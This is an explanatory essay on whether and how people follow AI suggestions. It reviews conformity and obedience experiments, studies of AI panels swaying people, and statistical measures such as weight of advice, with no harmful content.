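# Whether people follow AI suggestions, and how following is measured

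## What it means to follow a suggestion

Following a suggestion means acting or answering as it says because of the suggestion. Psychologists have studied how people follow one another's lead since at least the 1930s, and engineers have long worried that operators rely too much or too little on automatic equipment. AI systems now make suggestions too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people ask them about jobs, friendships and relationships. People also let them draft messages and screen job candidates. Counting how often people do what these systems suggest isn't enough to measure following, because nobody observes what they would have done without the suggestion.

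A woman gets a job offer with a salary a little below what she hoped for, and she asks a chatbot how to answer. It suggests thanking the employer and asking for five per cent more, and drafts the email. She sends it. Did she follow the suggestion?

She may not have followed the suggestion. If she had already decided to ask for five per cent before she opened the chatbot, she simply agreed with it, and the suggestion changed only some wording. If she was about to accept the offer as it stood, the suggestion changed what she did, and she followed it. If she had meant to ask for ten per cent and ended up asking for seven, she followed it partway. The reply might also have made her think about terms in general, so that she left the salary alone and asked for a later start date. In that case the chatbot influenced her, but she did not follow its suggestion.

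A person can agree with a recommendation but not with the reason given for it. Park and colleagues describe a parent choosing between a promotion and time with the children. One adviser recommends turning down the promotion because being present matters, while another recommends turning it down because that leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. The parent can accept that decision and still find the second reason repellent.

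Whether a suggestion helped is a separate question from whether it was followed. When there is a right answer, the standard terms are over-reliance for accepting a wrong recommendation and under-reliance for rejecting a right one, as worded in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). A job negotiation has no agreed right answer to check the advice against. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) says that over-reliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgements generally, because they lack a benchmark for "correct". The outcome isn't a reliable guide either. If the employer withdraws the offer, the advice may still have been a reasonable risk, and the employer might have withdrawn it anyway.

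### The terms and where they come from

The oldest terms for following a suggestion come from social psychology, which distinguishes conformity from compliance. *Social Influence*, a review of the field by Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), describes conformity as changing one's behaviour to match the responses of others. A woman who negotiates because all her friends negotiated is conforming, even if nobody asked her to. Compliance is going along with a request. The request can be implicit, as in a political advertisement that praises a candidate without mentioning a vote, but the person recognises that they are being urged to respond in a certain way. *What Is Social Influence?*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes conformity pressure as blending into compliance once it is explicit enough.

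The word "compliance" has other meanings. The encyclopedia entry *Compliance and Conformity* uses it to mean conforming outwardly to gain rewards or avoid punishment, whatever the person privately believes. In research on alarms, it means acting when an alarm sounds.

Obedience is doing what someone orders because of that person's position. Cialdini and Goldstein separate it from mere compliance by whether authority comes from a place in a hierarchy, like a commander's, or from knowledge, like an expert's. A chatbot has no rank over the woman with the job offer. Software that assigns warehouse shifts comes closer to having rank over workers, since it is backed by the company's authority.

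None of these words quite fits someone who asked for a suggestion and is free to ignore it. Psychologists of judgement and management researchers call following such a suggestion advice-taking. They usually study it with the judge-adviser design, in which a person answers a question, sees advice and then gives a final answer. For numerical estimates, they often report the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved from the first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the full distance between them. Much of the field doesn't use this design. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues sorted 143 studies into two streams, laboratory experiments and observational fieldwork in organisations.

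The terms "reliance" and "trust" come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and from the newer field of human–computer interaction. Reliance is observable use of a suggestion in a decision. Trust is an attitude towards the adviser, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. The most often repeated definition of trust is Lee and See's, which Culley and Madhavan (2013) quote in *Trust in automation and automation designers*: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its user to understand fully.

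Trust can guide people's reliance on a system without determining it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, observes that people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or find out what the system can do. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did, and neither can asking them whether the AI influenced them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, treats people's opinion of the AI, their recognition of its influence and the actual change in their decisions as separate outcomes. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also distinguishes persuasion, a change in attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, a chatbot could convince a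 woman that negotiating is wise, but she could still lose her nerve and not negotiate.

### Evidence and approval

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons people go along with others. Informational influence leads someone to accept what another person provides "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads someone to conform to another person's positive expectations, which are those that create good feeling when met and alienation when not. The two often occur together, but a person can say what the group wants to hear without believing it, or accept an opponent's belief as good evidence without wanting to please the opponent.

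Deutsch and Gerard designed an experiment to separate normative from informational influence. They used a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a participant matches the length of a line after hearing several others, secretly working for the experimenter, agree on a plainly wrong match. In one version, everybody sat together and spoke aloud. In another, partitions hid the participants from each other, they answered by pressing buttons, and lights on a panel showed what the others had supposedly chosen. Both versions gave participants the same information, but they risked more disapproval face to face, so a difference in how often they conformed points to normative influence. A further version kept the partitions and promised Broadway tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. The prize created an obligation to the other members, but it should not have made their answers much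 better evidence of the correct match.

Deutsch and Gerard also considered machines. Suppose someone judges which of two lines is longer, then learns that a measuring instrument gave a different result, and experience has taught her to think the instrument infallible. She may well change her mind, but they thought this could hardly be normative influence "except in the most indirect sense".

That fits a ruler better than a chatbot. A chatbot writes in sentences and may compliment the user on a good question. If a manager expects everyone in the office to use it, a worker may also follow its suggestions partly for approval, most plausibly the manager's. Deutsch and Gerard also allowed that the expectations can be a person's own, so someone who likes to think of herself as quick to adopt new tools might follow a suggestion for that reason. Most influence from AI is probably still informational,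 but this is hard to show in a given case because, as Cialdini and Goldstein say, the two motives are often difficult to separate both in theory and in experiments.

### What the person would have done otherwise

Saying that the woman followed the chatbot means that she would have written a different email without its suggestion. The email she sent doesn't show whether she would have. Suppose 100 people with similar offers consult the same chatbot, it tells all of them to negotiate, and 82 do. The agreement rate is 82 per cent. If 70 of the 100 would have negotiated anyway, the suggestion increased the number who negotiated by 12. If it also put nobody off, it persuaded 40 per cent of the 30 people who would otherwise have accepted the offer as it stood. So 82 per cent, 12 people and 40 per cent each answer some version of "how often do people follow?" The 12 is a net figure, so the suggestion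 might have persuaded 17 people and put off 5 who dislike taking instructions from software.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They hold that a level of reliance can't be defined when the two answers match. This definition is right for counting changed decisions, but it leaves out a person who was wavering and was reassured by the chatbot's agreement.

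Researchers cannot observe the same person making the same decision both with and without a chatbot's suggestion, so they estimate the suggestion's effect. They record a first answer before the suggestion appears, compare people who get a suggestion with a control group who get none, or randomly assign which suggestion each person sees.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded first answers. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. This design shows who changed their answers, whereas the usual over-reliance label covers anyone who ends up sharing the AI's wrong answer, including someone who held it from the start. But people sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice,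 so a careful study also needs people who answer twice unaided. Writing an answer down may also commit a person to it, which can reduce the following that the study is meant to detect. Deutsch and Gerard expected such commitment and varied its strength: some participants wrote their judgements on unsigned sheets that they later threw away, some signed the sheets and handed them in, and some used a child's magic pad and wiped each judgement off. Asking for a first answer is also a little artificial, because many people open a chatbot before they have formed any view.

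A control group avoids both the commitment and the artificiality. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares clinicians who saw an AI's advice with clinicians who worked unaided. Some of the advice listed treatment plans to avoid. The unaided group is almost indispensable for this kind of advice, because a clinician who avoids a plan she would never have chosen has not followed the advice. The comparison gives only the net difference between the groups, the 12 in the example above, and cannot identify which individuals the advice influenced. It also requires that the two groups were alike to begin with.

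Randomising the advice itself works even when no answer is uniquely correct. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each employee then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, selected at random, and could revise their choice. One portfolio was aggressive and the other conservative. The researchers placed each final portfolio on a scale between the two recommendations, with the conservative one at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. The pass-through is the average position of the people who saw the aggressive portfolio minus the average position of those who saw the conservative one. If those averages were 0.6 and 0.5, for example, a tenth of the difference in advice would have reached people's choices. Because the advice was randomised, only the advice can explain a gap larger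 than chance would produce. But the method measures the effect of getting one recommendation instead of the other. If getting any AI advice made people take more risk, both averages would rise by the same amount and the pass-through would not change.

Outside experiments, researchers may have none of this and rely on what people say. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, attributes a regretted action to the AI only if the user explicitly connects the two, as in "I followed your recommendation and it was a mistake". If a user reports making a terrible decision last week but doesn't mention the AI, it does not count. This rule excludes coincidences, but it misses everyone who followed a suggestion and never came back to report it, and it accepts the user's account of the cause without checking it.

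### Habit, temperament and learning

Someone who followed a chatbot's suggestion last week is quite likely to follow one this week. One possible reason is path dependence, which means that earlier choices or experiences change later choices even when the present situation is the same. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that the term has become a "trendy way to say that history matters", and insists on finer distinctions, such as whether the order of past events matters or only the number of each kind, and whether the past changes the next few choices or the long-run pattern. For a chatbot user, the questions are whether five good suggestions followed by five bad ones affect her later choices differently from the reverse order, and whether any effect lasts.

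The chief rival explanation is a stable trait. Some people may go along with suggestions more than others, always have and always will, and then past following predicts future following without causing it. The economist James Heckman (1981) set out the problem in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, with employment as the main example, and explained it with urns. Let drawing a red ball stand for following a suggestion. In one scheme each person has an urn with a different mix of red and black and puts every ball back after drawing it. Those who drew red before will tend to draw red again, but only because their urns were redder all along. In another scheme everybody starts with the same urn, and drawing red adds more red balls. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour and a red draw adds one red, the chance of red on the next draw is two in three after a red and still one in two after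 a black. Here the past really does change the future. (By Page's strict standard even this urn fails to qualify as path-dependent, because only the number of red draws matters and not their order. The broader definition includes it.)

A table of who followed what could look much the same under both schemes. Heckman's test is whether an otherwise identical person who had not had the experience would now behave differently. Records of the same people over time help if the analysis gives each person a separate baseline. Ignoring these baselines makes past behaviour seem more influential than it is. A person's baseline can also drift. Heckman describes an urn whose contents change at random between draws, regardless of what was drawn. Similarly, a hectic month at work might make a person follow more suggestions for a while, without any one act of following leading to the next. An experimenter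 can test the effect of early experience more cleanly by randomly choosing who gets it.

Learning is the other rival explanation, and a subtler one, because past experience does cause the change. If a chatbot's suggestions have turned out well, a person who relies on it more is using the evidence. Heckman's test would not rule this out, because an identical person without the experience would lack that information and so behave differently. Separating learning from path dependence in the narrower sense requires holding the information fixed. If two people have seen the same suggestions and the same results, but only one acted on them, and that person is now more willing to follow suggestions than the other, the adviser's accuracy cannot be the reason.

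Habit is harder to distinguish from judgment when the adviser changes. Someone who got good results from following one chatbot and then follows a different one may be doing so out of habit, or may have reasonably concluded that chatbots tend to give decent advice.

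## Conformity and obedience experiments with people, robots and AI

In the early 1950s Solomon Asch devised the line-matching task that Deutsch and Gerard later borrowed. People judging alone almost never get it wrong, so when a participant repeats a wrong answer that everyone else has just given, the group's answer is very probably the reason.

### Asch's experiment

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine male college students sit in a classroom for what is presented as a study of visual judgement. The experimenter shows them two white cards, one with a single line and the other with three. One of the three lines matches the single line, and the other two differ from it by between ¾ inch and 1¾ inches. The students say which line matches, answering aloud in seating order. Only one of them is a real participant. The rest are confederates,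 people secretly working for the experimenter, who have left him a seat near the end so that he hears almost all of their answers before giving his own.

Everyone agrees for the first two rounds. In the third, the confederates all name the same wrong line. They do this in 12 of the 18 rounds, called the critical trials, and answer correctly in the other six so that the participant won't suspect a plot.

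Asch (1956) ran this experiment with 123 participants from three colleges and reports in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* that they gave a wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of the critical trials. A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, erred less than 1 per cent of the time. Twenty-nine participants, about a quarter, never gave in to the group, while six gave in every time, and the median participant gave in on three of the 12 critical trials. Most people therefore contradicted the group most of the time, but about three in four gave at least one answer that they would have been very unlikely to give alone.

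Asch interviewed the participants afterwards. Some of those who gave in had quickly decided that the group was right, which is informational influence. Others thought that disagreeing revealed some defect in themselves, and tried to hide it. Others said they hadn't wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. All those who gave in underestimated how often they had gone along, which is a reason to distrust people's own reports of how much an adviser sways them.

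Participants erred in 3.6 per cent of critical trials against one confederate, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Larger groups, of up to 15, added little to the error rate. Errors also depended heavily on whether the majority was unanimous. When one other person in the room answered correctly, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual level. Even when a confederate broke with the majority by choosing a line that was further off, participants erred only 9 per cent of the time.

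Resisting the group did not seem to make people more likely to resist it again. In one version, an ally answered correctly for six trials and then switched to the majority's answers. Before the switch, 18 of 27 participants never gave in. Afterward, participants gave in about as often as people who had never had an ally. The switch itself may have had an effect, because errors rose less when the ally left the room instead, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

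People were very consistent, though, as long as the situation stayed the same. Asch also ran a series of 36 critical trials with 19 participants, and nobody who held out for the first eight gave in later. The experiment can't show whether this was due to temperament or whether people may have felt committed to their first few answers.

### Replications

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments that used tasks like Asch's, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Participants conformed in 29 per cent of critical trials on average, and the rate in individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. Experiments that used Asch's exact lines and live confederates averaged 25 per cent, which is lower than his own figure. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. It tended to be higher in countries where people put more weight on the group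 and less on the individual, but 97 of the experiments were American and most other countries contributed only one or two.

Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 people, each of whom sat among five confederates for ten line tasks, six of them critical. Participants erred in 33 per cent of the critical trials. The error rate was 25 per cent in the randomly chosen half who were promised one Swiss franc for every correct answer. *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, also lists a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where participants followed the majority in 35.4 per cent of critical trials.

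In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader review, paying people for correct answers cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The experiment had only 90 participants, but the pattern makes sense. Payment gives people more reason to say the right answer if they can see it. If they can't, the others' answers may be the best evidence they have, and the payment gives them a reason to use those answers.

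The Bern participants also filled in questionnaires on intelligence, self-esteem, the need for social approval and the Big Five personality traits. Only openness to experience was clearly linked to conformity, and more open people conformed less. The personality questionnaire had only two questions per trait, so it could easily have missed a modest link.

Franzen and Mader then replaced the line judgements with five yes-or-no political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power. Some participants, chosen at random, heard all the confederates say yes to a question, and the others heard them all say no. On trade unions, 72 per cent of those who had heard yes also said yes, compared with 29 per cent of those who had heard no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions.

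Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and compare it with the 33 per cent for lines, but the two figures measure different things. The figure for lines compares people under group pressure with people under none, who made almost no errors. The political figure, like the pass-through in the Korean pension experiment, compares people pushed one way with people pushed the other. Everyone heard the group before answering the political questions. If the two pushes were equally strong, each shifted the answers by only about 19 percentage points.

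### Obeying instructions

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, studied how people respond to orders from someone in charge, which Asch's participants never received. In his *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told 40 men to give another man stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers in a learning task. The shocks were fake and the victim was an accomplice. Twenty-six of the 40 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. The voltage rose in small steps, so each order required only slightly more than the participant had already done, as in the foot-in-the-door technique of starting with a small request. In a later version, the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end.

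Later researchers ended the experiment sooner for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger, in *Replicating Milgram* (2009), stopped once participants had shown whether they would go past 150 volts, where the victim first demands to be let out. Seventy per cent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent at the same point in Milgram's version. In a Polish replication from 2017, 72 of 80 participants pressed all ten switches in front of them.

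In these experiments, an official in the room insists that the participant harm someone. Most AI suggestions involve no such pressure. The nearest machine counterpart is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Li and colleagues. A robot first guided each participant through a building, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and the robot pointed out a way to leave. All 26 participants followed it, including those it had just guided badly.

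Because all 26 participants followed the robot, the experiment could not detect a small effect of its earlier mistakes. Even if one in ten people would refuse to follow it, a sample of this size would occasionally contain no refusals. Smoke and an alarm also give people little time to think, and participants may reasonably have assumed that a university would not put a robot that did not work in charge of an evacuation. The experiment had no comparison with a human guide or an illuminated sign, so it does not show that people defer to robots in particular.

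The emergency seems to have mattered a lot. Computerworld (2016) reported that in other experiments, without the emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In a small follow-up with the alarm and smoke, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants did not leave the way they had come in. Some of them may have been standing still beside the robot out of hesitation rather than following its directions.

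### Robots and AI in place of the group

Experiments that replace human confederates with robots have had mixed results. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, conclude from earlier work that people conform less to robots and virtual characters than to other people on simple visual tasks. Robots have more influence when the task is uncertain, such as judging what someone is feeling, and when they look or behave more like humans. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, cite a 2018 experiment in which robots produced almost as much conformity as people did, even on a perceptual task. Age may also matter. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (2018), Vollmer and colleagues had three small robots give wrong answers on Asch's line task. Adults mostly ignored the robots, but children aged seven to nine often repeated their answers.

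Venerina and colleagues replaced the lines with 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They divided 165 people in Russia among four conditions. One group answered without any influence, and another joined a video call with six confederates. The other two groups heard what they believed was an AI, but a hidden assistant was playing recordings of a synthetic voice. One of these groups heard only the AI's supposed choice, while the other also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates or the recordings gave an answer that most Russians would reject.

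On the study's index, where a lower score means more conformity, the group with six confederates averaged 1.12, the group whose AI gave reasons 1.23 and the group whose AI gave none 1.56. One AI that gave reasons therefore produced nearly as much conformity as six people who gave none. No condition had a person giving the same reasons, however, so the extra influence may come from the reasons and have little to do with AI. The index is also hard to interpret, because its reference answers come from the uninfluenced group, yet closeness to them is scored as conformity with advisers whose script contradicted that group. Until this is explained, the comparison is weak evidence.

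Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether several AIs influence people more than a single AI does. They recruited 348 participants through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone in an American census earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. The study used the judge-adviser design, and the advice was predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the participants' own first answers.

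The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which a person changed to the AI's answer, or to the majority's answer when there were several AIs. It depended on whether the AIs agreed with each other, but the number of AIs made little difference.

| Switch rate in Tsuchiya and Baba | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, all agreeing | 84% | 56% | 63% |
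| Three AIs, split two to one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, split four to one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, split three to two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

As in Asch's experiments, a single dissenter weakened the majority's influence. In panels of five, this effect was statistically significant for reoffending and dating, but not for income. Unanimous panels also led people into mistakes. When three AIs were all wrong about a person's income and the participant was initially right, participants kept their correct answer only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when the panel was split.

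The researchers did not assign agreement at random, though. Whether the models agreed depended on the case, and they probably agreed more often on the clearer ones. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice.

### Agreement as evidence and as pressure

A person could respond to the panels in this way without feeling any social pressure. Suppose that two answers are equally likely to begin with, that each AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If three AIs agree, the chance that they are right is

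0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93 per cent.

If three AIs split two to one, one vote on each side cancels out and the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single AI. Likewise, a panel of five that splits four to one is as good as three AIs that agree, and one that splits three to two is as good as one AI. So someone who treats the votes purely as evidence should switch much more often for a unanimous panel than for a divided one.

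Participants did that, but they did not fully follow the arithmetic. In all three tasks, they switched less for a three-to-two panel than for a single AI. The disagreement seems to have put them off, and some wrote that it confused them. The arithmetic also overstates the panel's reliability, because models trained on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes. This overlap can be extreme with chatbots, since the answers of five agents running on the same underlying model are closer to one opinion repeated five times than to five independent opinions.

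Tsuchiya and Baba think their participants responded to both evidence and pressure, but their results suggest that on questions with a right answer, people treat agreement among AIs mostly as evidence. Some participants described pressure, and one wrote of feeling obliged to go along once the AIs formed a majority. But on a scale from 0 to 6, the average rating for pressure was between 1.1 and 1.6 in every condition with ordinary AI panels. The researchers also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AIs more intelligent, switched more. In the main study they found a significant link in three of 18 comparisons, when about one would be expected by chance. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly raise the switch rate.

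Pressure may play a larger part where there is no right answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The agents agreed with the participant on one issue and disagreed on the other, and they presented the same content regardless of how many there were. With several agents, people moved further towards the agents' opinion and reported more pressure to align with them. Some described wanting to belong to the group. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and with five, more people rejected the arguments and moved the other way.

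Even here, participants could have treated the additional AIs' answers as additional evidence. Neither study ran a cleaner test, which would follow Deutsch and Gerard by keeping the AIs' answers fixed while varying whether the AIs learn the participant's final decision.

### What carries over to a private chat

Someone who asks a chatbot a question at home does not have to answer in front of a group. Asch tested a somewhat similar situation by having 14 participants arrive "late", so that they wrote their answers down while the confederates spoke theirs aloud. Errors fell to 12.5 per cent of critical trials, about a third of the usual rate. But the answers were not fully private, because all but one participant assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the group's.

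Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity between experiments where the group learned the participant's answer and the 14 experiments where it did not. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. Together, the results make it likely that people sometimes go along with others even when their answers are private, but they don't show how much privacy reduces conformity.

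A single chatbot can influence people more than Asch's result with one confederate suggests. Asch's participants adopted that person's error only 3.6 per cent of the time, but they could see the lines they were judging. On the harder questions in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people switched in a third to a half of their disagreements with a single AI. People also bring most questions to a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and they can ask it for reasons or argue with it, whereas Asch's confederates only called out numbers.

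For the same reason, his 36.8 per cent cannot be used to estimate how often people accept a chatbot's mistakes. In his experiment, the group was wrong two times out of three, the right answer was plain to see, and nobody had asked for the group's opinion.

The effect of a dissenter may carry over better, because it appeared with both Asch's confederates and AI panels. But in a chat with one AI, nobody disagrees with the suggestion unless the user already doubts it or asks someone else.

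## How far people move their estimates towards advice

In Asch's task, a participant could only accept or reject the group's answer. When the answer is a number, a person can also move part of the way towards someone else's answer, and researchers can measure how far. They have mostly asked about facts that few people know, such as the distance between two cities or the calories in a bowl of rice.

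### The judge-adviser design

In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. After answering all 15 questions, they saw each one again on a computer, with their own estimate and an adviser's, and gave a final estimate. For each question, the adviser was newly picked from 50 other students who had answered earlier. The participants were not told the correct dates, but they earned a shekel, about 30 cents, for every final estimate that was more accurate than average.

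Psychologists call the person who makes the final estimate the judge, hence the name of the judge-adviser design. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, an adviser says 160, and she settles on 124. She has moved 24 of the 60 coins between her guess and the adviser's, so the weight she gave the advice is 24/60 = 0.4. It is called a weight because her final estimate is a weighted average of the two numbers: 0.4 × 160 + 0.6 × 100 = 124. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her guess and 1 if she had taken the adviser's number.

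Yaniv's students gave advice an average weight of 0.27. In the sample question, the student dates the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser dates it to 1830, so a weight of 0.27 would give a final estimate of about 1885. Twenty-eight of the 30 students had an average weight below 0.5. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency to favour one's own estimate egocentric discounting.

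### Where the formula breaks

The formula divides by the gap between the advice and the first estimate, so when the gap is small, a small revision can produce a large weight. If the woman first estimates 100 coins, the adviser says 102 and she ends up at 105, the weight is 5/2 = 2.5. She probably just thought again and came up with a slightly different number, but the weight makes it look as if the advice strongly influenced her. If the adviser also says 100, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined.

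Researchers usually count values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. In *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) studied 147 decisions on a television game show. They adjusted ten values this way and dropped three more because the advice was identical to the first estimate.

Setting negative weights to zero makes people look more receptive to advice than they are. Suppose the first estimate is 100 and the advice is 110, and everyone ignores the advice but gives a slightly different number the second time, half of them 105 and half 95. The weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which correctly average to zero. After the cut-off they are 0.5 and 0, so people who ignored the advice seem to have moved a quarter of the way towards it. Reducing weights above 1 to 1 has the opposite effect. In Yaniv's experiment, over 95 per cent of final estimates fell between the first estimate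 and the advice, so the distortion is usually small. It could matter more in a study where much of the advice is close to people's first estimates.

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, replace the ratio with a regression. Rebholz (2023) writes the model as

final estimate = w × advice + (1 − w) × first estimate + error,

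and estimates w from all the answers together, allowing it to differ between people and between questions. Take the two coin examples, in which the woman moved 24 coins across a gap of 60 and 5 coins across a gap of 2. The average of the two ratios is 1.45, which is absurd. The simplest version of the regression multiplies each gap by the movement, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the squared gaps:

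(60 × 24 + 2 × 5) / (60² + 2²) ≈ 0.40.

The tiny gap now has little effect. An answer with a gap of zero would add nothing to either sum, so it could be kept.

Even a better formula for the weight people give to advice would miss some of its effects, such as increased confidence. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), 27 students estimated distances between European capitals. They thought their adviser had ranked seventh out of 100 earlier participants, but a computer generated the advice by adding or subtracting between 5 and 75 per cent of the student's own estimate. When the advice was closest to their first estimate, students kept that estimate about 80 per cent of the time, so most of the weights were zero. Yet the closest advice raised their confidence most, and advice no longer raised it once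 the gap reached 35 or 40 per cent.

Close advice therefore had an effect that the weight doesn't measure. A chatbot's agreement might similarly reassure someone who was wavering. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* proposes a measure that would detect this effect. It covers how advice changes the probabilities people assign to all the possible answers, as well as their single best guess.

In the capitals experiment, students gave little weight to advice that was closest to their own estimates. The weight rose steeply as the gap grew, then slowly declined. The distance they moved, as a share of their first estimate, kept growing. A second experiment with calories gave the same pattern. Yaniv had found that weight falls with distance, but he sorted the gaps into only three groups, which could have hidden the low weights for the closest advice. The average weight in a study therefore depends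 partly on how far the advice was from people's own estimates, and two studies can differ for that reason alone.

### Declining, adopting and compromising

An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves 40 per cent of the way towards the advice, or that 40 per cent of people adopt it completely and the other 60 per cent ignore it.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model that keeps these cases apart. It has two stages. In the first, the judge declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only a judge who compromises gets to the second stage, which settles how far to move. The model estimates the probability of each first-stage choice, and then the average and spread of the weights among those who compromise. The overall average is

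average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight among compromisers.

If 60 per cent of people decline the advice and 40 per cent adopt it, the average shift is 0.4 of the distance from their first estimate to the advice. The average is also 0.4 if 30 per cent decline, 10 per cent adopt and 60 per cent move halfway (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5).

The model allows a factor such as the adviser's expertise to affect one stage without affecting the other. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data from Schultze and colleagues, they found that advice close to people's own estimates had low weight because more people declined it outright at the first stage. They describe the first stage as a low-effort choice and the second as a high-effort judgement, but this is an interpretation, since the model uses only the numbers people gave. Some apparent refusals may also be due to rounding, because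 someone who thinks in tens has no number available between 100 and 105.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this kind of model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. Responses varied a lot between studies and between people, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Løhre and Halkjelsvik report that in a handful of earlier laboratory studies, participants rejected advice completely 25 to 60 per cent of the time and adopted it completely 2 to 13 per cent of the time.

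An average move of a third of the way towards the advice can come from people who often keep their original estimate and sometimes move halfway. The typical person in these experiments doesn't move a third of the way each time.

### The average across studies

The largest summary of average weights is a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, which combines 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Løhre and Halkjelsvik use this meta-analysis as a point of comparison.

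That narrow interval describes only the average. Sampling error explained almost none of the variation among the 346 results in the meta-analysis. More than half of the variation was between conditions of the same study, and most of the rest was between studies. There were also signs that studies that found low weights were missing from the literature, in which case the true average is probably somewhat below 0.39.

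What participants knew about the adviser made the clearest difference:

| Description of the adviser | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 32% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| High quality | 48% |

The gap between the low-quality and neutral figures is small and statistically borderline. Correcting for missing studies lowers the high-quality figure to 41 per cent, which would narrow the whole range further.

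The kind of question also mattered, at least when participants had no reason to think the adviser good or bad. They moved 35 per cent of the way towards the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55 per cent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as share-price forecasts. The meta-analysis found no effect of age, gender or a country's individualism, though very few of the studies included children or people over 65. It covers only numerical estimates, so it can't be used to predict how often someone will take a suggestion to change jobs.

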